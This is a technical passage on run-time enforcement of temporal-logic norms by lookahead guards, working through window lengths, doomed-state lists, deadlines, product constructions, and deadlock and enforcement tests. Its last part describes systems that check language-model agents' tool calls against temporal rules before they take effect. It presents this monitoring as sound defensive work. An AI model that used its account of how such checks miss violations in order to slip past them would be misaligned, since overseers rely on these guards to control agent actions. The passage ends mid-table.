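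The operator "next" causes a separate problem at the last state of a view. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, distinguish a strong and a weak version. Strong "next *q*" requires a next state in which *q* is true, so it is false at the end of a finite sequence, where weak "next *q*" is true. Bauer and his co-authors point out that at run time a next state will certainly follow, and only its facts are unknown.

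The 2015 paper has only the strong version of "next", which is always false at the end of a view. Suppose a system has a single state that repeats forever, in which *p* and *q* are both true. Its only run complies with "always (if *p* then next *q*)". But at the end of every view *p* is true and "next *q*" is false, so the canonical guard blocks the only available step, however long the window is. This contradicts Proposition 8, which states that some window is sufficient for every safety norm. The builder can repair the guard by replacing "next *q*" with "not next not *q*", which is equivalent on infinite runs but true at the end of a view.

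### Why two steps are too few

The model with two branches shows how a short window fails. One branch leads through *s*1 and *s*2 to *s*3, the only state that violates the norm "always *p*". The other leads through *s*4 to *s*5.

With a window of 2, the enforcer in *s*0 examines the paths "*s*1, *s*2" and "*s*4, *s*5". Neither contains a violation, so the guard opens both *s*1 and *s*4. If the agents choose *s*1, the enforcer next examines "*s*2, *s*3", finds the violation and closes *s*2. But *s*1 has no other next state, so the system is stuck.

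| Window | Path examined from *s*0 toward *s*3 | States open after *s*0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *s*1 | *s*1, *s*4 | The system can get stuck in *s*2 |
| 2 | *s*1, *s*2 | *s*1, *s*4 | The system can get stuck in *s*1 |
| 3 | *s*1, *s*2, *s*3 | *s*4 | Perfect enforcement |

A window of 3 is enough because the guard detects the coming violation while the system can still take the other branch. Shorter windows also prevent the violation, since the guard always blocks the last step into *s*3, but the guard then deadlocks, and the operator must either stop the system or accept a violation.

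The position at which the enforcer evaluates the formula also matters. The printed definition uses the last state of the view. The guard formula "always *p*" can give a different answer there than at the candidate's position, although Alechina and colleagues state that the two positions are equivalent. Suppose that *s*3 leads to a new state *s*6, where *p* is true forever. With a window of 4, the path toward the violation is "*s*1, *s*2, *s*3, *s*6". The formula is true at *s*6, so the guard opens *s*1 and later *s*3. The formula is false at the candidate *s*1, so a guard that evaluates it there correctly closes that state. The canonical guard gives the same answer at both positions because its formula refers back to the start of the history.

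### Optimistic and cautious guards

Control engineers studied the same problem in the early 1990s. *Limited Lookahead Policies for the Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Moulton, Marasco and Rudie, 2020) explains a method that Chung, Lafortune and Lin published in 1992. After every event, a supervisor projects the system's behaviour a fixed number of steps ahead. Some sequences of events reach that limit before the supervisor can determine whether they are legal. An optimistic supervisor treats these as legal, and a conservative one treats them as illegal.

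A longer window never makes an optimistic supervisor more permissive, and it never makes a conservative one less permissive. Chung and his co-authors say a *run-time error* occurs when the supervisor has no action left that is guaranteed to be safe. A conservative supervisor that has a safe action at the start never encounters this error later, but an optimistic one can, as the guard with a window of 2 does in *s*1.

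A builder can make a cautious guard for "always *p*" in a similar way. This guard opens a state only if the enforcer finds a path through it on which *p* stays true until some state repeats. If a state repeats, the agents can continue forever without a violation. In the model with two branches, the enforcer finds no repetition on either branch with a window of 2, so the cautious guard opens nothing after *s*0, which the builder can discover before the system starts. With a window of 3, the enforcer finds the path "*s*4, *s*5, *s*5" and the guard opens *s*4.

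If the cautious guard has an open step at the start, it never deadlocks. The agents can always follow the path that justified the last step, and once they reach the loop, they can repeat it. But the cautious guard may need a longer window than the optimistic guard. If a loop of ten states replaced *s*5, the cautious guard would need a window of 12 to cover the first repetition. The optimistic guard would still need only 3, because the path to the violation would not get longer.

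Kumar, Cheung and Marcus, in *Extension based Limited Lookahead Supervision of Discrete Event Systems*, propose a third approach, in which the supervisor assumes that any sequence of events may follow the known steps. This supervisor is generally less restrictive than a conservative one, and the assumption is useful when some events cannot be blocked. The approach does not help with the trap in the two-branch model. If the enforcer can block every step, the assumed futures after "*s*1, *s*2" include some in which *p* stays true, so a window of 2 would still let the system into *s*1.

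### How long the window must be

For "always *p*", a window equal to the number of states in the model is enough, provided that every initial state has a compliant run. Suppose the enforcer finds a path of this length, starting with the candidate, on which *p* is always true. If a state occurs twice on the path, the agents can repeat the part between the two occurrences forever. Otherwise, the path contains every state of the model, so *p* is true everywhere and no violation is possible. The candidate is safe in both cases. For a norm that depends on the history, the same argument applies to the states of the product.

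Bounded model checking, which searches a model for violations up to a fixed depth, uses a similar argument. Clarke, Kroening and colleagues (2005), in *Computational challenges in bounded model checking*, ask how deep the search must go before a negative result is conclusive. To rule out an endless path on which *p* is always true, the search must go as deep as the length of the longest path from an initial state that visits no state twice. Kroening, Ouaknine and colleagues, in *Linear Completeness Thresholds for Bounded Model Checking*, add that this bound is tight in the worst case. A path that reaches a state where *p* is false is easier to find, because the search only needs to cover the shortest route to that state.

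Clarke and colleagues note that finding the longest path without repetition between two states is NP-complete. A guard can use a smaller bound that is easier to compute, because it only has to recognise doomed states, from which every continuation violates the norm. A path from a doomed state to its first violation passes only through doomed states and never repeats one, so the window never needs to exceed the number of doomed states. In the model with two branches, the doomed states are *s*1, *s*2 and *s*3, and the required window is exactly 3, whereas the bound based on all states would be 6.

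Alechina and colleagues show that a lookahead window of 1 is enough for "always *p*" if every state can repeat and every initial state has a compliant run. The agents can then remain in any state where *p* is true, so reaching such a state never makes a later violation unavoidable.

Moulton and colleagues calculate windows for a larger example, in which a supervisor directs aircraft around an airfield. Two aircraft may never occupy the same section of airspace, and the supervisor cannot block the notice that another aircraft is about to arrive. With at most five aircraft in the air, the model has about ten million states, but an optimistic supervisor needs a window of only 29 events, one more than the length of the longest relevant sequence before the supervisor can lose control. A conservative supervisor needs 33 events if the model is changed to mark all safe states as acceptable endpoints.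 Without this change, no conservative window is sufficient, because another aircraft can always arrive before the airspace is empty.

### Walking backwards from the violation

The 2015 paper gives an algorithm, Algorithm 1, that computes the window from the model before the system starts. It works backwards from the states that violate the norm. For "always *p*", a corrected version has three steps:

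1. List every state in which *p* is false.
2. Add every state whose next states are all on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

In the model with two branches, the list grows as follows.

| Round | State added | Reason | Longest path to the first violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *s*3 | *p* is false | 0 steps |
| 1 | *s*2 | It leads only to *s*3 | 1 step |
| 2 | *s*1 | It leads only to *s*2 | 2 steps |
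| 3 | none | *s*0 can still go to *s*4 | – |

A state joins the list one round after the last of its next states does, so its round number equals the length of the longest path from that state to a first violation. If all the listed states are reachable, the required window is the number of the last round that added a state, plus 1 for the step into that state. Here, it is 2 + 1 = 3.

The longest path is easy to find because the search covers only doomed states. If some of these states formed a loop in which *p* was always true, the agents could stay in the loop forever and would not be doomed. The paths therefore contain no loops before the first violation. In a graph without loops, the longest path from a given starting point can be found in time proportional to the number of edges. Kroening and colleagues use the same fact in a different algorithm.

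Alechina and colleagues report that their algorithm runs in time proportional to the number of states times the number of steps in the model. They conclude in Proposition 9 that a builder can check in polynomial time whether a given window is sufficient. This result covers *state-based safety norms*, which have the form "always ψ", where "next" is the only temporal operator in ψ.

Unlike the corrected version, the printed algorithm begins with the states whose next states all violate the norm, and it can leave out a violating state that has a safe exit. Suppose again that *s*3 leads to *s*6, where *p* is true forever, and that the system can also go directly from *s*0 to *s*3. The printed algorithm lists *s*1 and *s*2 but not *s*3, so a guard that relied on this list would allow the direct step into the violation.

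The printed algorithm also records paths, and it does not stop them at the first violation. In the original model, it follows the loop at *s*3 once and returns "*s*1, *s*2, *s*3, *s*3". A builder who counts the states on this path gets a window of 4, one more than necessary. Using the round numbers avoids this error and removes the need to store paths.

### Storing the list instead of searching

Once the builder has the list of doomed states, the enforcer no longer needs to search ahead. In *s*0, it closes *s*1 because *s*1 is on the list, without examining *s*2 or *s*3. According to Proposition 10 of the 2015 paper, a guard with one step of lookahead can perfectly enforce every state-based safety norm in this way. For "always *p*", this holds if the list includes all the violating states and the system does not start in a doomed state.

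A stored list saves time during the run, but the builder has to examine the whole model in advance and compute the list again whenever the model changes. In the airfield example, this happens each time an aircraft enters or leaves. A supervisor that searches a window after every event can use the current model each time without examining all of its states.

The search can take a lot of computation if the enforcer follows every path separately. With ten next states per state and a window of 6, there are a million paths. For "always *p*", the enforcer can instead record which states are reachable without a violation after one step, after two steps and so on. This merges paths that reach the same state in the same number of steps. The enforcer does this separately for each candidate and closes the candidate if no states remain before the edge of the window. It can stop early and open the candidate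 if it finds a loop in which *p* is always true.

Successive searches also overlap, because the window moves only one step at a time. Moulton and colleagues describe a method by Chung, Lafortune and Lin that computes the results recursively. It assigns costs to the states at the edge of the window and works back layer by layer. Illegal states have infinite cost. An optimistic supervisor assigns zero cost to all other states at the edge, while a conservative one assigns them infinite cost.

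### When a list of states is not enough

The list fails for some norms that Proposition 10 covers. Suppose the office must acknowledge every complaint in the next step. The norm is "always (if *p* then next *q*)", where *p* marks a complaint and *q* an acknowledgement. The system has three states:

- *complaint*, where *p* is true and from which the office can go to *acknowledge* or *idle*
- *acknowledge*, where *q* is true and from which the office goes to *idle*
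- *idle*, where neither fact is true and from which the office can stay in *idle* or receive a complaint

None of these states is doomed, because the office can answer a complaint with an acknowledgement and can remain idle forever if no complaint arrives. The list is therefore empty, and the guard allows the office to go from *complaint* directly to *idle*, which violates the norm. The builder cannot fix this by adding *idle* to the list, because the violation is the step from *complaint* to *idle*, and listing *idle* would also prohibit idleness when no complaint is waiting.

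The list in the 2015 paper can also omit a doomed state. Alechina and colleagues begin with the states where *p* is true and no next state has *q*. They then add the states from which every path leads to one of these. Suppose *p* is true in *x*, which can lead to either *y* or *z*. Both *p* and *q* are true in *y*, which leads only to *z*. Neither is true in *z*, which repeats forever. Every run from *x* violates the norm, whether it goes to *z* directly or through *y*. But the list contains only *y*, and omits *x* because the direct path from *x* to *z* avoids *y*. A guard that remembers whether an acknowledgement is due avoids both errors.

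The canonical guard does not have this problem, because it evaluates the norm over the whole history. After "idle, complaint", it closes *idle* even with a window of 1, since the view already contains the violation. The builder still has to use the weak version of "next". With the strong version and a window of 1, the guard would never open *complaint*, because the acknowledgement would always be outside the view.

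### Why a moving window fails for obligations

Obligations without a deadline are liveness norms, which guards often cannot enforce perfectly because no finite history violates them. According to Proposition 12 of the 2015 paper, the canonical guard can still enforce such a norm, though not necessarily perfectly, if its window is long enough. The proposed window is the smallest number of steps in which the system can fulfil the norm. If there are several initial states, this number is calculated for each and the largest is used. Alechina and colleagues give the length of the formula times the number of states as an upper bound on the window.

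A three-state model shows that this window may not be enough. The system starts in *s*0 and moves to *a*. From there, it can stay or move to *b*, where it remains forever. The fact *p* is true only in *b*, and the norm is "eventually *p*". For example, *a* could mean that a query is waiting, and *b* that the office has answered it.

The shortest route is "*s*0, *a*, *b*", so the proposed window is 2. At the start, the guard finds *b* two steps ahead and allows the move to *a*. In *a*, it checks whether the agents can stay there for one more step. The path "*a*, *b*" still reaches *b* within the window, so the guard allows them to stay. Because the window moves forward with the system, the check gives the same result at every later step, and the agents can remain in *a* forever.

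A longer window does not help, because it also moves forward. With a window of 1, the system instead deadlocks in *s*0, because *b* is out of view at the start and the guard closes *a*. No fixed window enforces the norm in this model, because the guard does not force the agents to take the route it has found to *b*.

For "eventually *p*", the proposed window works if every initial state has a path to *p* and the agents cannot postpone *p* forever while it remains reachable. Every step the guard allows then leaves a short enough path to *p*, so the agents eventually reach it. In models where the agents can postpone *p* forever, the guard needs a rule that limits the delay.

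### Counting a deadline from the start

One repair is to keep the end of the guard's lookahead window in place instead of moving it forward with each step. The builder chooses a deadline *D* and requires *p* to be true at position *D* at the latest, so the window shrinks by one with every step. Once *p* has been true, the guard allows every step.

The enforcer does not have to search for *p* each time. Before the system starts, the builder calculates the distance of every state from *p*, meaning the smallest number of steps to a state where *p* is true. Alechina and colleagues suggest Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, to calculate such distances from the initial states. Until *p* has been true, the guard opens a candidate exactly if

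position of the candidate + its distance from *p* ≤ *D*.

In the three-state model, *s*0 has distance 2, *a* has distance 1 and *b* has distance 0. With a deadline of 5, the guard returns the following answers while the query is waiting.

| Position of the candidate | Is *a* open? | Is *b* open? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes, since 1 + 1 ≤ 5 | not reachable from *s*0 in one step |
| 2 | yes, since 2 + 1 ≤ 5 | yes |
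| 3 | yes, since 3 + 1 ≤ 5 | yes |
| 4 | yes, since 4 + 1 ≤ 5 | yes |
| 5 | no, since 5 + 1 > 5 | yes |

The system can therefore stay in *a* from position 1 to position 4, looping three times after it arrives, and must then move to *b*. The guard cannot deadlock, because each candidate it opens leaves enough time for the shortest route to *p*.

The deadline must be at least as large as the greatest distance from an initial state to *p*. The window proposed in Proposition 12 equals this distance, so it is still useful as the shortest possible deadline. If some initial state has no path to *p*, no deadline is sufficient.

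The guard perfectly enforces the stricter norm "*p* by position *D*", but, as any deadline would, it excludes some runs that comply with the original norm. A longer deadline allows more of these runs but makes customers wait longer. To convert a time limit such as ten minutes into a number of steps, the builder must also know how long one step takes.

For an obligation that recurs, such as answering every query, each deadline must start when its query arrives. If several queries can wait at once, the enforcer needs a separate count for each, and the model must show whether the office can meet all the deadlines together.

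### Requiring the distance to fall

Another repair uses the distances but no deadline. Until *p* has been true, the guard allows only next states that are closer to *p* than the current state. Distances are whole numbers and cannot fall below zero, so *p* must eventually become true. If *p* is reachable, such a next state always exists, because the shortest route to *p* begins with one.

In the three-state model, the guard allows the step from *s*0 to *a*, where the distance falls from 2 to 1. From *a*, it allows only the step to *b*, because staying at *a* would leave the distance unchanged. The enforcer needs to store the table of distances and whether *p* has been true, but not the number of steps taken.

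This repair restricts the agents more, because it forbids all waiting and can exclude a route only one step longer than the shortest. Suppose the system can also go from *s*0 through *c* and *d* to *b*. The distance to *p* is 2 from *c*, the same as from *s*0, so the guard blocks the move to *c*. A guard with a deadline of 5 would allow this route.

| Guard for "eventually *p*" | Behaviour in the three-state model | Effect on compliant runs |
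|---|---|---|
| Moving window of 2 | Can stay in *a* forever | Excludes none, but allows a violation |
| Deadline of 5 | Reaches *b* at position 2, 3, 4 or 5 | Excludes runs with more than three extra loops |
| Falling distance | Reaches *b* at position 2 | Excludes every run that waits in *a* |

The rule needs an adjustment if the norm contains several obligations. Suppose the system can go from *s*0 to *x* or *y*, and must return to *s*0 from either. The fact *p* is true only in *x*, and *q* only in *y*. The norm is "eventually *p* and eventually *q*". From *s*0, a rule that reduces the distance to *p* allows only the move to *x*, and one that reduces the distance to *q* allows only the move to *y*. Together, the two rules block both moves, so the system deadlocks at the first step, although it could satisfy the norm by visiting *x* and *y* in turn.

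The builder can avoid this by measuring one distance to fulfilling the whole norm. This distance depends on the current state and on which facts have already been true. It starts at 3, because the shortest route visits *x*, returns to *s*0 and then visits *y*, or does the same with *y* first. If the system visits *x* first, the distance falls to 2 there and to 1 after the return to *s*0. The system can make this return without breaking the rule because the guard distinguishes *s*0 before the visit to *x* from *s*0 after it.

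## Testing the guard and turning it into a running component

A guard formula that looks right can still leave the agents without a next step or let a violation through. A builder can search the model for both faults before the system starts, but this search can take a long time and needs a formula that somebody has already written. The builder can instead compute the guard from the norm and the model in a way that rules out both faults.

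### Testing for deadlock

The tests use a branching-time logic, which adds two quantifiers to LTL with past. E means "on some run that continues the history so far", and A means "on every such run". X, G, P and Y stand for "next", "always", "once" and "yesterday". According to Proposition 6 of Alechina and colleagues, the guard for a formula γ is deadlock-free if and only if every initial state satisfies

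EXγ ∧ AG(AX¬γ → P¬γ).

The part before "∧" requires at least one open state at the start. The part after it requires that if γ is false in every possible next state (a dead end), γ was already false in the current state or an earlier one. The guard should then have blocked the history before it reached the dead end.

But the guard never checks the first state, so γ can be false there without blocking anything. Suppose *x* leads only to *y*, *y* leads only to *z*, and *z* repeats forever. The system starts in *x*, the fact *p* is true only in *y*, and the guard formula γ is *p*. The guard allows the move to *y* but blocks the move to *z*, so the system gets stuck in *y*. The printed test still passes, because *p* was false in *x*.

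For pure past formulas, a small change corrects the test:

AG(AX¬γ → P(¬γ ∧ Y true)).

"Yesterday true" excludes the first position, so the test now counts only failures on which the guard has acted. The formula no longer needs a separate part for the start. At the first position, the right side of the implication is false, so γ must be true in at least one next state. In the small model, the corrected test fails after "*x*, *y*", as it should.

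If γ contains future operators, the "¬γ" on the right must become "¬Eγ". The guard opens a state when γ is true on some run through it, but the agents may then follow a different run where γ is false.

Alechina and colleagues give three upper bounds for the deadlock test. The correction does not raise them.

| Guard formula | Bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Any formula of LTL with past | 2EXPTIME | The canonical guard |
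| At most one temporal operator, and none for the future | PSPACE | pay implies (not edit since approve) |
| No temporal operators | P | not pay |

A problem in the class 2EXPTIME can take time that grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where *n* is the size of the input. The bound in the middle row is higher than necessary. One bit can store the value of one past operator, so the builder can search, in polynomial time, a model with at most two copies of each state. With *k* past operators, there are at most 2ᵏ copies of each state.

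### Testing for enforcement

By Proposition 7 of the same paper, a deadlock-free guard for γ enforces a norm φ if and only if every initial state satisfies

A(GXEγ → φ).

"GXEγ" is true on a run if the guard opens every state of the run after the first. The formula therefore requires that every run the guard allows complies with the norm. The builder has to do the deadlock test first, because a guard that opens nothing allows no runs and would pass this test for any norm.

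Alechina and colleagues show that testing whether a guard formula enforces a norm is PSPACE-hard and in 2EXPTIME. It is PSPACE-hard because the guard formula "true" allows every step, so testing it is the same as LTL model checking, which is PSPACE-complete. For pure past guard formulas, "Eγ" means the same as "γ", so the test is model checking for LTL with past, which is also PSPACE-complete. The 2EXPTIME upper bound therefore matters only for guards that look ahead.

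Neither test detects a guard that blocks too much. For example, the guard that never allows *pay* passes both. Reversing the implication gives a third test, A(φ → GXEγ), which requires the guard to allow every compliant run. The guard that never allows *pay* fails this test because it blocks the compliant run "wait, approve, pay" followed by "wait" forever. A guard that passes all three tests enforces the norm perfectly.

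### Building the guard from the norm

Testing is intractable even for guard formulas without temporal operators, so Alechina and colleagues look for guards that enforce a norm by construction. Their list of doomed states enforces "always *p*", but it does not enforce "always (if *p* then next *q*)", because there the previous state determines whether a step is allowed. The same backward search works for this norm if the builder applies it to the product of the model and a suitable memory.

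Suppose the norm has the form "always α", where α is a pure past formula. The builder proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a memory that shows whether α is true in the current state. This can be a set of stored truth values, or the state of a deterministic automaton, a machine that moves to exactly one next state for each set of facts it reads.
2. Build the product. Start with each initial state and the memory that results from reading it, and add every pair of a state and a memory that the system can reach.
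3. Mark every pair in which α is false.
4. Mark every pair whose next pairs all have marks, and repeat this until nothing changes.
5. Check the initial pairs. If one of them has a mark, no guard can enforce the norm from that starting state.
6. Store the unmarked pairs.

During the run, the enforcer tracks the current pair of state and memory. For each candidate state, it computes the resulting memory and opens the candidate if the new pair is unmarked.

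This guard cannot deadlock, because step 4 marks every pair that has no unmarked next pair. Every run it allows complies with the norm, because α is true in all unmarked pairs. It blocks no compliant run, because every run from a marked pair violates the norm at that pair or later. The marking takes time proportional to the number of steps in the product if the program keeps a count of each pair's unmarked next pairs.

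For the invoice norm, α is "pay implies (not edit since approve)", and the memory is one bit for "not edit since approve". The update rule is

new bit = approve, or (old bit and not edit).

This gives the same six-state product as before. The only violating pair is *pay* with the bit at 0. Step 4 marks no further pairs, since the office can move to *wait* from any state. The finished guard fits in a small table.

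| Candidate | New bit if the old bit is 0 | Open? | New bit if the old bit is 1 | Open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait | 0 | yes | 1 | yes |
| edit | 0 | yes | 0 | yes |
| approve | 1 | yes | 1 | yes |
| pay | 0 | **no** | 1 | yes |

The product also supplies test cases for the finished program. Starting from *wait*, the office has 64 histories of four states. The guard allows 35 of them, so a program that allows any other number contains an error.

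### Repairing "*p* requires *q* next"

In the complaints office, a complaint (*p*) requires an acknowledgement (*q*) in the next state. With a past operator, the norm is "always (yesterday *p* implies *q*)". The memory is one bit that stores the value of "yesterday *p*", which is 1 if there was a complaint in the previous state.

Starting from *idle*, the system can reach four pairs of state and bit: (*idle*, 0), (*complaint*, 0), (*acknowledge*, 1) and (*idle*, 1). The last is the violation, since the office has returned to *idle* without acknowledging a complaint. The guard blocks (*idle*, 1) but allows (*idle*, 0), which a list of states could not do.

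The method also finds the doomed state that the 2015 list missed in the earlier three-state example, where every run from the first state violates the norm. In the final state *q* is false, and the system always enters it from a state where *p* is true, so step 3 marks the final state with the bit at 1. Step 4 then marks the middle state, because its only next pair is marked, and then the first state. If the system starts in the first state, the builder knows in advance that no guard can enforce the norm.

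### Evaluating past formulas step by step

The enforcer can evaluate every pure past formula step by step, in the same way as it updates the invoice bit. Havelund and Roşu (2002), in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, describe a generator that turns such a formula into a short program. They developed it at NASA for checking the executions of other programs. It relies on rules that look back only one step:

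- "Once *a*" is true now if *a* is true now or "once *a*" was true one step ago.
- "*a* since *b*" is true now if *b* is true now, or if *a* is true now and "*a* since *b*" was true one step ago.
- "Yesterday *a*" is true now if *a* was true one step ago.

The generated program keeps two bit arrays, *pre* for the previous state and *now* for the current one, each with one entry per subformula. It fills *now* from the smallest subformulas to the largest, so it has already computed every value it needs. Then it copies *now* into *pre* and waits for the next event. Processing *n* events with a formula of size *m* takes time proportional to *n* × *m*, and the memory does not grow with the history. Havelund and Roşu note that the program only has to carry over one bit per temporal operator, so their example with nine subformulas needs only three bits.

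Their program is a monitor, which reads events after they happen. To use it as a guard, the enforcer has to compute *now* separately for each candidate and leave *pre* unchanged until the system has entered a new state. If a refused attempt changes the stored bits, later answers are wrong. For example, a second norm might forbid edits after noon. If an agent attempts one and the enforcer refuses it but still clears the approval bit, the enforcer will then also refuse a proper payment, although the invoice has not changed.

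Havelund and Roşu assume that monitoring can begin in the middle of an execution and that nothing changed before then. Their operator "previously *a*" therefore has the same value as *a* in the first state, whereas "yesterday *a*" is always false there. As a result, "not previously true" is never true, so it cannot mark the first state, and a canonical guard that relied on it would allow nothing. A builder who reuses their generator for the formulas in the 2015 paper has to set the initial value of each "yesterday" formula to false.

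Some norms need more than stored truth values. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, gives one example, a limit on the rate of false alarms over a moving period. Past LTL has no arithmetic, so the builder must encode the possible counts as facts or use a richer language.

### What future operators cost

A norm with future operators also needs a deterministic memory, which can be much larger than the memory for a norm with only past operators. *A General Automata Model for First-Order Temporal Logics (Extended Version)* (2024) reports that building a deterministic automaton takes singly exponential time for pure past formulas but typically doubly exponential time for LTL. For n = 5, 2ⁿ is 32, while 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ is 2³², or about four billion. Builders benefit from the faster construction only if they write the norm with past operators from the beginning, because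 translating a future formula into a past one can make it very long.

Norms that are not safety norms need more than an automaton with marked violations. *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)* (2022) describes the usual replacement, a deterministic parity automaton, which a program can construct from any LTL formula in doubly exponential time. Each state has a number, and in one common version the automaton accepts a run if the largest number that occurs infinitely often is even.

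The builder forms the product as before but keeps exactly the pairs from which some accepted run continues. The result is the canonical guard. If every initial pair remains and the remaining product contains no rejected run, this guard enforces the norm perfectly; otherwise, no guard does. For "eventually *p*" in the two-state model, the run that stays in *s*0 forever is rejected but remains in the product, so the builder has to add a deadline.

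A builder can use *formula progression* to avoid constructing the whole automaton. *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (2024) describes it as splitting a formula into requirements on the present state and on the rest of the sequence. After a complaint, what remains of "always (if *p* then next *q*)" is "*q*, and always (if *p* then next *q*)". If the candidate action is *idle*, this formula reduces to "false", and the guard blocks the action. If it is *acknowledge*, the original norm remains.

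Progression can make the remaining formula exponentially long, as *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026) shows, even though the smallest automaton for that formula is essentially the one for the original. It can also detect a violation too late. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo use progression to check the actions of language-model agents in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), and note that their program reports a permanent violation only when the remaining formula simplifies to "false".

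Suppose an office must eventually answer every query but must never answer a customer who has withdrawn. If a customer withdraws before getting an answer, the remaining formula contains "eventually answer, and always not answer". Nothing can satisfy this, but the formula never changes to "false" if the office stays silent, so the program must also test whether the remaining formula can still be satisfied. Even then it would miss traps that exist only in the model. The backward search through the product finds those.

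### Computing a norm from an objective

A builder may know what a norm should achieve but not what it should forbid. In *Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems* (2022), Alechina, De Giacomo, Logan and Perelli compute the norm from an objective. They write objectives in ATL\*, a temporal logic that also expresses what agents can bring about. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the agents in group A have strategies that guarantee φ, whatever the other agents do.

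One of their objectives is that every ambulance can park in its own place at the hospital one step after it is ready:

⟨⟨i⟩⟩ always (readyᵢ implies next parkᵢ), for every ambulance *i*.

A norm can achieve this by forbidding everyone else to park there. An LTL norm cannot express the objective itself, because the objective is that the ambulance is able to park, whether or not it chooses to. The four researchers call objectives of this kind strategic permissions. A strategic prohibition instead requires that certain agents be unable to do something, for example that a group of young offenders cannot organise a road race. A speed limit for everyone would prevent the race but also slow the ambulances, whereas a limit for that group alone would not affect them.

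The computed norm bans actions based on a finite memory, as do the dynamic normative systems of Huang and colleagues, but it bans actions of individual agents instead of joint actions.

To find such a norm, the researchers add to the system a player whose moves are sets of bans. A norm that achieves the objective exists if this player has a strategy that does so, and the strategy's memory becomes the norm's memory.

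In their running example, agent 1 can only wait, and agent 2 can wait or ask. If agent 2 asks, the next state is *work*, and if both wait, it is *rest*. The objective is to give agent 1 two *rest* states after every *work* state. The printed norm bans asking one step too late. When *work* first becomes true, the memory is still in its initial state, which forbids nothing, so agent 2 can ask again and *work* follows *work*. The error may come from the construction with the extra player, whose bans take effect one step after it chooses them. A correct norm needs only one bit, which records whether the previous state was *work*. It forbids agent 2 from asking when the current state is *work* or the bit is 1.

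The 2022 paper's definition of a norm also has no condition like deadlock-freedom, so a norm can forbid every action of an agent. The system then has no runs, and the norm could meet the objective only because there are no runs that violate it. A builder should add Huang and colleagues' condition that some joint action always remains available.

The time required depends on how often the objective alternates between "some strategy" and "every strategy":

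| Problem | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Find a norm for a strategic permission | in 2EXPTIME |
| Find a norm for a strategic prohibition | in 3EXPTIME, or 2EXPTIME if it covers all agents |
| Find existing norms whose removal achieves an objective | 2EXPTIME-complete |

Checking whether a given system satisfies an ATL\* objective is 2EXPTIME-complete. Finding a norm for a permission is in the same class in the worst case, and for prohibitions the upper bound is one exponential higher. These bounds apply to large inputs, so a builder may still manage small systems, such as the one with agents 1 and 2. For a large system, writing the norm by hand and using the product construction is more realistic.

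### Running checks on language-model agents

Several recent systems check temporal rules before a language-model agent's tool call takes effect. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for simulated military logistics and casualty evacuation. One of its rules allows a flight to launch only if it received clearance within a set period beforehand. The program applies each proposed call to a copy of its model of the world, evaluates the rules there, and changes the real record only if the call passes. The same precaution keeps refused attempts out of the *pre* array.

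The published timings differ by several orders of magnitude.

| System | How it checks a step | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Kekatos and colleagues | Past-time rules, together with rules on locations and text | 1.8 microseconds for the past-time rules alone, 5.2 on average for the full check |
| Xiao and colleagues | Formula progression | 0.16 milliseconds per call |
| *VIGIL* (2026) | A logic solver | 0.27 seconds for the decision |

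The systems handle different rules and tasks, so the table does not rank the methods. The figure from Kekatos and colleagues also excludes language model and network time. *VIGIL* takes an average of 4.38 seconds for a complete trace, but 92.5% of that is spent on one language model call that translates the rules. With all three methods, the decision itself takes little time compared with tool calls that last seconds.

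When Xiao and colleagues tested their checks on customer-service tasks, the checks added a median of 0.135 seconds to tasks that otherwise took about two seconds. The share of forbidden requests that the system blocked rose from 32% to 98%, while the success rate on permitted tasks fell only from 91% to 90%. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for the program, so an independent replication would be useful.

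Xiao and colleagues also test their rules for conflicts in advance, by checking whether some sequence satisfies all of them. This is weaker than a deadlock test. In the model with two branches, the norm "always *p*" passes because the run through *s*4 satisfies it, but agents that enter *s*1 still get stuck. The program of Kekatos and colleagues likewise judges the proposed call without searching for a compliant continuation. In their simulations, four out of five episodes with a refused call still ended in a compliant outcome.

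A program can contain errors even when the formula it implements is correct. Kekatos and colleagues compared their past-time rules with MonPoly, an established monitoring engine, on 18 test sequences, and both reported violations at the same six points. They then generated random scenarios and found an error that their hand-written tests had missed. The program refused all 33 legitimate requests to open a certain kind of data channel, because one part filed authorisations under the partner's name and another looked them up under the partner's domain. The deadlock and enforcement tests could not have revealed this, because the error was in how the program determined the facts.

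Timing can cause a similar error. One tool call often makes several facts true at once, and Kekatos and colleagues warn that a program that reads them one after another will miscount the steps. Suppose a single call in the complaints office both acknowledges a complaint and records the time. If the enforcer reads the time as a separate state, it finds a complaint followed by a state without an acknowledgement and refuses a proper call.

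The enforcer also has to know which facts will be true in a candidate state. In the 2015 model, it can look them up, but the output of a tool call is unknown until the call has run. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), therefore lets rules refer only to outputs from earlier steps. Xiao and colleagues check each output before passing it to the agent, but withholding an output does not undo the call's effects.

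## When the enforcer cannot block or see everything

In the 2015 model, the enforcer can block any next state and knows every state the system has passed through. Real enforcers cannot control the weather or the passing of time, and they often have only a few sensors. A guard can still enforce many norms under these limits, but it usually has to block some compliant behaviour too. Sometimes there are several best guards, none of them the most general, and the builder has to choose among them.

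### Steps that nobody can block

Suppose a truck is on a road or on a bridge, and the wind is low or high. The enforcer can close a barrier to stop the truck from entering the bridge, but nobody can stop the wind from rising or falling at any time. In each step, the truck moves, the wind changes, or everything stays the same. The norm forbids being on the bridge in high wind, and the truck starts on the road in low wind.

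The basic rule for doomed states fails here. It does not list the bridge in low wind as doomed, because a truck there can still leave. A guard based on this list lets the truck enter and later tries to block the step in which the wind rises, but it cannot stop the wind.

The builder therefore needs a stricter rule, which marks a state if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. The state violates the norm.
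2. An unblockable step leads from it to a marked state.
3. All its next states have marks.

The builder applies conditions 2 and 3 repeatedly until no further state gets a mark.

| State | Marked? | Reason |
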